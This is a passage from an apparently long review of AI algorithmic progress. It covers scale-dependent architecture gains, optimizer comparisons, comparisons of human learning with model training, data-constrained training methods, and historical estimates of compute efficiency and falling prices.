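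Gundlach and colleagues point out that some real designs may behave like the hypothetical redesign Q, which looked like a mistake at the smallest budget. The lack of a large gain in small trials, including many of the trials of redesigned transformers, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### A clean break or one step among many

Writers on AI forums have argued for years over whether the transformer shows that a single idea can cause a sudden jump in capability. Those who think it does say that a few small changes could not have turned recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, into transformers, and that recurrent networks stopped making good use of extra compute at around 100 million parameters. They argue that without the transformer, companies would have tried a larger recurrent model, been disappointed and stopped, and the unused potential would have kept growing until someone found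 the missing idea.

Their opponents describe the transformer as the result of a series of steps. Researchers added attention, the mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens, to translation systems three years before the transformer, and tried versions of self-attention in between. The transformer paper itself combined several ideas. Researchers had also fitted power laws to LSTM language models by 2017, so steady scaling did not begin with the transformer. On a chart of the best language-model losses over time, the opponents see no jump when transformers appeared, and at most a steeper slope afterwards.

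The experiments give some support to both sides. One change of architecture was worth far more than all the small improvements combined, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of many equal steps. However, the LSTMs kept improving throughout the range tested, only more slowly. Results from models of 20 million parameters cannot establish what happens at 100 million. The baseline was a plain 2012-style LSTM without attention, so a team that already used attention in 2017 would have gained less than 77-fold by switching.

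According to one sceptic, a jump on this pattern would require researchers to be using methods that stop improving at one level of compute while working with budgets far above that level. The better method would also have to be worth more than a factor of ten at those budgets. This is possible, but a field that spends heavily on large runs has strong reasons to notice when they stop producing better results.

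### How the choice of baseline changes the rate of progress

Scale-dependent gains also make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose a company kept using the same modern transformer design with a mixture of experts, and each year trained a new model with about four times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, but that they would remain twice as efficient as a dense transformer.

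If the first model had a gain of 1,000 over an LSTM, the model three years later would have a gain of about 4,300. Anyone measuring against the LSTM would report rapid algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything. The gain would be real in the sense that an LSTM would need that much more compute, but it would not show whether next year's algorithms will be better than this year's.

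The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) applies this point to transformers since 2018. Its author, who has no experience training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since then, apart from the transformer itself, have probably raised efficiency less than tenfold, or roughly 30% a year. The estimate excludes better data, methods for handling long texts, and reasoning.

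This mistake can distort an overhang argument in either direction. A fast historical trend measured against LSTMs may lead people to expect a steady supply of new ideas when the trend mostly reflects gains from one old idea. But if invention is slower than the trend suggests, a new idea that brings a given gain represents more years of progress. A tenfold efficiency gain equals about two years of progress if efficiency triples every year, and nearly nine if it grows by 30% a year.

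### How much weight the study can bear

The models in the ablations were very weak. A loss of 5.3 is equivalent to guessing among about 200 equally likely tokens. Training sequences were only 128 tokens long, so the experiments could hardly detect improvements that matter mainly for long texts. The factor of 352 also depends on extrapolating to the 2023 budget, which is tens of thousands of times larger than the largest run in the experiments.

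Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation depends on the slopes. They changed the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The estimated total gain, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the study is better evidence about where the gains came from than about how large they were.

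The comparison may also favor transformers, because developers have spent years learning to tune them, while very few have tried to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, but they acknowledge that a wider search might find settings that make LSTMs scale better, which would reduce the share of the gains credited to the transformer.

They took the gain from mixtures of experts from other papers, most of which suggest a factor of about 2 or less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 7, based on the Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same computation per token. It also cites a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that matched the dense LLaMA 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5. Its highest figure, 11, compares the training times of DeepSeek-V3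 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differed in much more than their use of experts.

If experts give a 7-fold gain, the total gain rises from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes' share of it falls from 88% to 77%. But Sanderson and colleagues think the benefit of experts also grows with scale. Counting it as a third scale-dependent change would raise the share to 97%. Newer methods for choosing the number of experts could add to the gain, but they appeared after 2023, when Gundlach and colleagues' study ends.

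### Tests with larger models and newer recipes

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested design changes on models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and checked when it reached the baseline's final loss. They expected some changes to help at every scale ("compute-independent") and others to help mainly at large scale ("compute-dependent").

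| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two changes hurt the smaller model and did little harm to the larger one, as the researchers had predicted. But the gains they called compute-independent shrank by almost half when the model doubled in size, so even these do not look constant. The reported gains are also inconsistent with the losses. In the larger model, both attention changes reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should give gains above 1. With only two model sizes and some doubtful numbers, the results are weak evidence for a general rule about scale.

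Their evidence for very large gains comes from older papers. The original transformer matched earlier translation systems with 20 to 50 times less compute, which is close to Gundlach and colleagues' figures for similar budgets. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, study co-author Josephson (2025) estimates that compute-dependent changes account for perhaps 99% of all past gains. Josephson concludes that developers need a lot of compute to find the most valuable ideas.

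Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress did not slow as frontier-scale runs became rarer. Josephson replies that what leading companies call a small experiment may now use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many effects that a university team would miss. If so, large companies are now more likely to find a scale-dependent gain while it is still modest than to overlook it for years, compared with the past.

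Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that extends the record to 2025. The experimenters took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Moving from the GPT-2 recipe to OLMo-2's was worth a factor of 3.7, and moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text a factor of 12.

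The combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This was again less than the product of the two separate gains, which is 44-fold. The model recipes alone improved by about 24% a year, so there is no sign of a hidden burst of architectural progress after 2023, at least at this scale. Better text filtering probably matters more for small models, which have little capacity to spare, and the tests could not measure the benefit of changes meant mainly to keep very large training runs stable.

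### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a more detailed record of how improvements add up. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

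An average record made training only 4.6% faster. METR rated each idea by originality and found that shallow and moderate ideas together sped up training by a factor of about 21, while deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed a factor of only about 1.5. One contributor gained 30% by adopting a newly released software library for attention. By origin, ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and inventions made in the contest 1.6.

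The speedrun therefore looks like many small steps, but it measures time on particular chips, and much of the early progress was catching up with known methods. METR cites two analyses that both estimate compute efficiency has improved by a factor of about 1.6–1.7 a year since the original GPT-2 in 2019. In a July follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% of speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, doubling the speed again would cost around $175,000, or more if the remaining ideas are harder to find.

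The contest can't show whether a change would help a model a thousand times larger. A change can set a record even if it works only on this model, and an idea that helps only at large scale would not set one. However, Muon, a new optimizer from the contest, has spread to very large models.

### Optimizers under fair tuning

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's weights in response to its errors at each training step. AdamW, long the standard optimizer, sets the step size for each weight separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a grid and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 reported that Muon matched AdamW with about half the compute. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were also trained with Muon.

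Many claims that new optimizers speed up training did not hold up in fair comparisons. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared a properly tuned AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely used recipe made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many of those claimed for new optimizers. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

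They also found that comparisons made partway through training can be misleading, because the ranking of two optimizers may reverse as the learning rate falls towards the end. Sanderson and colleagues' method counts the steps to a target loss within a run, so it is open to the same error.

Poor tuning can also hide a real gain. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that a 2% difference in loss can change the estimated compute by 40%, so slightly wrong settings can wipe out an improvement. They worked out how the settings for Muon and two similar optimizers should change as a model grows. The three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the settings followed those rules, but the advantage quickly disappeared under the wrong rules.

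The disagreement between the two teams is not fully resolved. Wen and colleagues' figure of 1.1 comes from models trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, while Qiu and colleagues studied models with a compute-optimal balance of model size and text, so the two results could both be right. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mixture-of-experts models, a further refinement reaches AdamW's loss with about half the compute, and that the improvement holds over a wide range of compute budgets, as a constant gain would.

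The theoretical study *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) simulated a much simpler problem than training a language model, in which only the last layer of a network is trained. On data meant to resemble language, a stand-in for Muon had a scaling exponent of 0.31 and a stand-in for AdamW had 0.16. If language models behaved like this, the gain from Muon would grow with every increase in size. But the tests on real transformers found gains that stayed level or shrank, and Ramani and Jain leave open whether their result carries over to such models.

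Saving compute may not save time, either. In *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026), a standard version of Muon used more than half of the training time for its own calculations, and AdamW did better on two small language models when both optimizers had the same amount of time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a similar problem in models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Models of every size learned more per step with Muon, but its slower steps cancelled some or all of the advantage. Better software can reduce this slowdown.

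Even in the most favourable results, an optimizer gives about a twofold gain, equal to roughly eight months of progress at a rate of threefold per year. Muon also took more work to scale up. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* reports that the approximation used in the speedrun is accurate enough for most layers of a much larger model, but would fail in some of the later layers without extra computation or better settings. DeepSeek-V4 already uses a more accurate approximation.

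## Comparison with human learning and training on limited data

People learn to speak, reason and do unfamiliar jobs after hearing far fewer words than a language model is trained on, and their brains may perform less computation than a large training run. An algorithm that needs much less data therefore exists, and it may need less compute too. This leaves room for efficiency gains far larger than the factors of 1.1 to 2 from recent redesigns and optimizers.

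### Words and operations by age twenty

Children reach adult-like grammar by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). At that rate, a twenty-year-old has heard about 200 million words. Reading a book a week adds perhaps 5 million a year. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens, or very roughly 34 trillion words, which is 170,000 times as many as the twenty-year-old heard. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) put the gap for typical language models at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times, so the gap has since grown.

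Estimates of the brain's computing rate are much less certain. Carlsmith (2020) estimates it in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* by counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signal per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough to match the brain, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 10¹⁴, about the speed of one high-end gaming card, is more than enough.

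Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds. The table compares the brain's total operations over that time with 10²⁶ operations, a round figure for a very large training run.

| Brain's operations per second | Total by age 20 | Compared with a run of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 16,000 times less |
| 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | 1,600 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 160 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 times less |
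| 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁹ | 6,300 times more |

If Byrnes is right, training even the small Qwen3 4B model took 14 times as much computation as training a person. If the top of Carlsmith's main range is right, the brain has hardly any compute advantage over the largest training runs. Carlsmith also estimated 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations per second for the whole brain by scaling up artificial networks that imitate the retina, and treats this as weak evidence that the main range is too low. The brain's advantage in data is therefore much better established than its advantage in compute.

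### What the comparison leaves out

Evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, which would make childhood more like fine-tuning a pretrained model. But the genome limits how much evolution could pass on. Its roughly 3 billion letters, at 2 bits each, come to 750 megabytes, whereas Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model's stock of facts, but it could encode an excellent learning rule and wiring plan, which may have taken an enormous search to find. Byrnes doubts that these are very intricate and thinks a small team could work out the details by trial and error.

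People also learn from sight, hearing and touch. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the writer Gwern argues that this cannot account for the gap, because most sensory input is redundant and people who are deaf or blind often have normal fluid intelligence. An image carries about as much information as a few hundred tokens. A person who took in one entirely new image per second, worth 300 tokens, for 16 hours a day would take in about 130 billion tokens by age twenty, 350 times less than DeepSeek's model was trained on. Children can also choose what to learn about, but Gwern points out that they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

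Breadth of knowledge better explains part of the gap. Gwern doubts that anyone could come close to a language model on a quiz as broad as the tests developers use. Models need some of the extra text to gain this breadth, since no learner can know an official's birthday without having come across it. A model that learned as efficiently as a person might learn to reason from 200 million words, but it would still have to read about medicine before it could answer medical questions.

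Even if the brain's advantage is real, researchers may not be able to copy it soon. Byrnes concedes that no one knows how the cortex works, despite decades of research and billions of dollars. Gwern notes that the brain-inspired learning rules proposed so far perform no better than backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. The human example is therefore good evidence that current models use data inefficiently, but it does little to show that researchers could soon fix this.

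### Whether a brain-like design would bring a sudden jump

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models will never lead to superintelligence, but that a different, brain-like kind of AI will. The cortex looks like one fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times, and it was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", which language models lack. He expects that someone will eventually find this core, and that the result will be abrupt.

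On this view, language models become useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. By the time such a system did anything impressive that language models could not, it would be nearly finished. Byrnes guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years, and that it might happen within a single training run. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes adds that such a system would depend little on training data and would be cheap to experiment with, so improvements would not accumulate slowly as they have in language models.

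Byrnes also predicts that one gaming card would be enough to train the system from scratch, and that training would take perhaps a couple of weeks if spread over many chips. These figures imply more than human efficiency. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a twenty-year education would take one such card about 24 years, or about 600 cards two weeks. But Byrnes suspects that a well-written program needs only about a hundredth of the operations that imitating neurons would take. Six cards could then do it in two weeks, using about 6 × 10²⁰ operations in total. That is a thousandth of what Chinchilla used, which matches Byrnes's separate guess of 1,000 times less compute than language models needed in 2022. Byrnes does not justify the factor of 100, however.

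Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the tests of silent reasoning described earlier, thinks a slower transition is more likely. Researchers will have weaker versions of the algorithm before anyone has the full one, and they may be able to combine these with language models. The new approach will probably first work on a huge cluster, using perhaps 1,000 times the brain's compute. Greenblatt therefore expects a large system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. A simple core doesn't guarantee fast progress either. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developing them to their current level took years of research.

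Byrnes replies that adding imitation would hinder a brain-like learner, and that the cortex is the essential part, so there is little else worth adding to a language model. Another critic argues that because evolution works by small steps, each of which had to be useful by itself, the brain's algorithm probably consists of several separately useful ideas. If there are 20 of them, researchers might find a few, build something valuable, and need years to find the rest. But even if a design was improved gradually, as the steam engine was, a piece-by-piece copy may not work until the last piece is in place.

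Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether half-finished versions of a brain-like system would be useful. Attention was useful for years before the transformer, which supports Greenblatt's view, though Byrnes could reply that a brain-like system would be different in kind. Byrnes also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools. If they instead do much of the research themselves, they may find a better learning algorithm sooner, but AI would already be far more capable by then, so the jump would be smaller.

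### Very large models trained on little text

Gwern suggests that learning from less data may not require a new architecture. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections and learns from little data, while language models have far fewer parameters and are trained on far more data. Perhaps a network with huge spare capacity can find general rules that a smaller one misses because it relies on memorised facts and shortcuts.

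The proposal is to train a dense model with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words of carefully filtered and very diverse text. The learning rate would repeatedly rise to a very high level and fall again. Each rise should throw the model out of the solution it has settled into (the "catapulting" of the title), so that it can settle into a better one as the rate falls. Gwern expects such a model to look bad for most of its training, remember little, and then generalise much as people do. The idea draws on "grokking", in which small networks memorise a set of arithmetic problems and learn to solve new ones only after much more training.

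Nobody seems to have tested this at the proposed scale. Gwern found essentially no research on language models with over 10 trillion parameters or on repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate in large ones, and rates the idea "unlikely". The amount of computation alone would not rule out a trial. One pass over 130 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10²² operations, so a thousand passes would take 8 × 10²⁵, less than the round figure used above for a very large run. But the parameters would fill 200 terabytes, and the passes would have to run one after another. Gwern suggests starting with small models and very hard arithmetic problems to see whether the new schedule improves the scaling exponent.

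### Learning grammar from a child's share of words

In the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers try to train the best language model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. A common test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model is right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 90% of the time.

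GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words, was the best of the models that Bazin and colleagues compared. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. ELC-BERT, which only fills in hidden words, scored 80% with 10 million words, while GPT-2, which only predicts the next word, scored 75% with 100 million. On this test, the better training method cut the data needed by more than a factor of ten.

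The extra compute is hard to determine. Most of the models made 3 to 10 passes over their training text, but the first two contests, including the one ELC-BERT won, did not limit passes. Since 2025 the limit has been ten, so a model can use up to ten times the computation of a single pass. GPT-BERT's winning version was also trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of text generated by a larger language model, so part of what it learned came indirectly from a much bigger training run.

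The contest has not reproduced children's language learning. Models trained on this little text still do badly on the rarer constructions that linguists find most interesting. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions, and it hardly beat chance at judging how to form questions, even when trained on more text. Training on child-directed speech instead of Wikipedia made no consistent difference, and neither did sorting the text from easy to hard.

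A diffusion language model won the 100-million-word track in 2025. These models learn to restore text in which many words are hidden. Each pass hides different words, so repeated passes over the same text can give the model new practice. The winner was trained for ten passes and used a version of GPT-BERT's architecture, but GPT-BERT's 86% from the year before is still the best BLiMP score in the comparison. The win shows that diffusion can compete when text is scarce, but not how much text it saves compared with a next-word model trained for the same number of passes.

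### Using compute to save text

The Chinchilla formula already allows a developer to use less text by making the model larger. The table uses the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and keeps the loss at Chinchilla's level:

| Training text | Parameters needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 70 billion | 1 |
| 700 billion | 170 billion | 1.2 times |
| 350 billion | 1 trillion | 3.7 times |
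| 190 billion or less | No size is enough | – |

Cutting the text needed by more than a factor of about seven requires a different training method. The simplest is to repeat the text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) writes the total tokens processed as D = U × N_E, where U is the number of unique tokens and N_E the number of passes. A 2023 study, described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), found that training on the same text for up to four passes worked nearly as well as training on fresh text. A developer can then use a quarter of the text with almost no extra compute, because the model processes as many tokens as before.

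This rule may not hold for the largest models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates from a new scaling law and finds that four passes suit models of about 3 billion parameters trained near Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. The recommended number falls as models grow or are trained on more tokens per parameter. With too many passes, a model overfits, learning the details of its training text at the expense of predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that more repetition eventually does harm, and that compute is then better used on a larger model. Strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training, reduced their measure of overfitting by about 70%.

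In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much models can learn from a fixed amount of text when compute is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the size Chinchilla's ratio recommends for that much text. With ordinary settings, the loss got no lower than 3.75, and larger models eventually did worse. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew, and the best single model matched an ordinary one trained on 2.1 times as much text.

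The researchers then trained several models separately and combined their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, matched what the ordinary recipe achieves with 3.75 times as much text. The often-quoted figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

The savings took a lot of compute. Under the team's tuning rule, each of the five models would read the text 16 times, for a total of about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. The team's data-scaling law gives the ensemble a loss of about 3.26. The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that a single model could reach this loss in one pass over about 3 billion fresh tokens, using about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The ensemble would then have reduced the text needed by a factor of about 15 and used about 60 times as much compute. The factor of 15 is larger than 3.75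 because the team's ordinary recipe also repeats its text. This is a rough estimate, since losses on different texts and vocabularies are not strictly comparable.

An ensemble also takes more compute to run, but a developer can avoid this by training a single model on its output. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained one model of the same size on this and the original text. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Their results also offer some evidence on Gwern's proposal. Much larger single models did learn more from the same text, but their loss fell smoothly with size towards a limit of 3.43. Kim and colleagues did not try Gwern's learning-rate schedule or look for human-like generalisation.

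The largest reported saving in data, 17.5-fold, comes from further training of an existing model on mathematics. Eight copies of Llama 3.2 3B, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained on the full 73 billion. Part of the saving came from better training settings, which the run on 73 billion tokens did not use. With 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch size alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Eight models process 32 billion tokens per pass, so three passes would take more compute than the run on 73 billion.

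*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a benchmark from qlabs.sh, limits contributors to 100 million tokens of text but sets no limit on compute. It reports that by March 2026 an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, a tenfold saving in text. Training the ensemble for one pass over the text takes about 10¹⁹ operations, 36 times as many as a whole training run on 1 billion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, and this type of training usually needs many passes.

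Time can be a tighter limit than the number of chips because training steps have to run one after another. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that reaching the lowest possible loss can take a prohibitive number of steps. Choosing better batch sizes and weight decay, and cutting the text into different sequences on each pass, improved the results. The tests covered dense models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion unique tokens, and the researchers expect that mixtures of experts could change their conclusions.

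### Whether text and compute can fall together

The first few repetitions save text with almost no extra compute, but the large savings from ensembles and further repeated passes required much more. These methods suit companies whose compute is growing faster than their supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite annual growth of fourfold for compute and 3% for web text. At that rate, a company's compute would take about three years to grow 60-fold, so the company would probably adopt these methods gradually.

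A better training objective is the best candidate for saving both text and compute. One such objective let ELC-BERT beat GPT-2 with a tenth of the words, but that result concerns grammar in small models, and the training may have taken many more passes over the text. If a new method made every token ten times as useful without extra computation, the old method would need ten times the text, and therefore ten times the compute, to match it. The human brain suggests that such a method is possible, but no experiment described here has demonstrated a tenfold saving in text at equal compute.

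## Estimates of efficiency gains from the historical record

Researchers use more than a decade of published models, a longer record than any laboratory trial provides, to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability falls and whether it has ever fallen suddenly. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed such estimates and found that their error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. They are so wide because nobody can observe efficiency directly.

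### The part that compute does not explain

The usual method treats algorithmic progress as the improvement left over after accounting for compute. A simple version is

capability = k·ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from each 2.7-fold increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If capability rises by g in a year, scaling alone would have needed e^(g/k) times the compute. Dividing this by the actual growth in compute gives the efficiency gain.

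Efficiency gains are hard to separate from the effect of more compute because newer models usually also use more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If each year's best model used five times the compute of the last and scored ten points higher, the data would look the same whether compute explained all ten points or none of them. Separating the two effects requires models that break the pattern, such as a recent model trained with little compute, but companies often keep their training compute secret.

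### Estimates of training efficiency

The earliest well-known estimate avoids this problem by holding performance fixed. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won a major contest in 2012. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year. But AlexNet's level of performance was seven years old by then, and efficiency gains at the frontier could have been larger or smaller.

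*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula for loss to over 200 results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The often-quoted total reduction of 22,000-fold over those eleven years corresponds to a slightly slower rate of 2.5-fold a year.

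The formula assumed that algorithms improve exponentially with time and that all developers have equally good ones at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that the second assumption could bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the fit attributes some of the effect of their algorithms to compute and understates algorithmic progress. If weaker developers use more compute to make up for poor algorithms, the fit overstates algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, which would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Ho, the study's lead author, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

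Ho also accepts that much of the measured gain may have come from using a few older ideas at larger scale, as the ablation experiments suggest. A commenter on Byrnes's post about algorithmic progress thinks the method could in principle avoid this confusion, because the data include models from the same period trained with different amounts of compute, but concedes that the close link between date and compute makes the results very noisy.

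Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises relative to the benchmark's difficulty. To separate the effect of compute from that of date, they estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Only three families, all from Meta, had enough data.

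The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale. The table shows what the simple formula above gives for that rate, with compute growing fivefold a year, alongside the published estimates, which come from a more careful calculation.

| Family used for k | k | Compute growth needed without better algorithms | Efficiency gain by the simple formula | Published gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
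| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 16-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold (1–10) |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 21-fold | 4-fold | 5-fold (2–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 98-fold | 20-fold | 20-fold (7–50) |

The published estimate of sixfold a year uses the average k. Because k appears in an exponent, a modest change in it moves the estimate from fourfold to twentyfold. Ho and colleagues do not know why LLaMA 3.1 gives such a different value of k, and they trust that value less. They also assume that k never changes, which rules out improvements that depend on scale.

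Test scores can reflect improvements that loss does not, including better reasoning and training data aimed at the skills being tested. This may be one reason the newer estimate is higher. Ho's best guess in 2026, counting all kinds of training, is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold rate would make the newer recipe about a million times as efficient. Ho finds this hard to explain by architecture alone, since the two designs are not very different, and thinks better data accounts for most of the gain.

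### Catching up and falling prices

A later model can also catch up with little compute by learning from a better one. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. Because this method requires a better model to exist already, it lets more developers reach an ability without raising the best level anyone has reached.

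Epoch AI gives another example of catch-up. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU. Comparing its score with those of other GPT models implies efficiency gains of two- to fivefold a year.

The price of using a model has fallen faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, about 1/725 of the cost.

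Prices fall fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a given level of capability. Two years later, they fall 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it, so part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins. A reader also pointed out that AI companies sell some services at a loss.

Hardware explains another part. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 9. In an earlier price study, Gundlach and colleagues used only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out hardware costs. This left a gain of about 3-fold a year.

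How prices are measured matters at least as much. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a quality-adjusted price index for 3,208 models from 86 providers fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The index covers the market as a whole, whereas Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the index's annual decline by 0.49 log points, or two thirds, but barely changed the ranking of models.

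Zhu also found that the price of completing a task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, which offset the lower price per token.

| Estimate | Quantity | What it holds fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Training compute | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7-fold |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2012–2023 | Training compute | Loss on text | 2.5–2.8-fold |
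| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute | Capability inferred from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (range 1–50) |
| GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b, 2020–2025 | Catch-up in training compute | MMLU score | 2–5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues' price study | Running cost of open models, without hardware gains | Benchmark score | About 3-fold |
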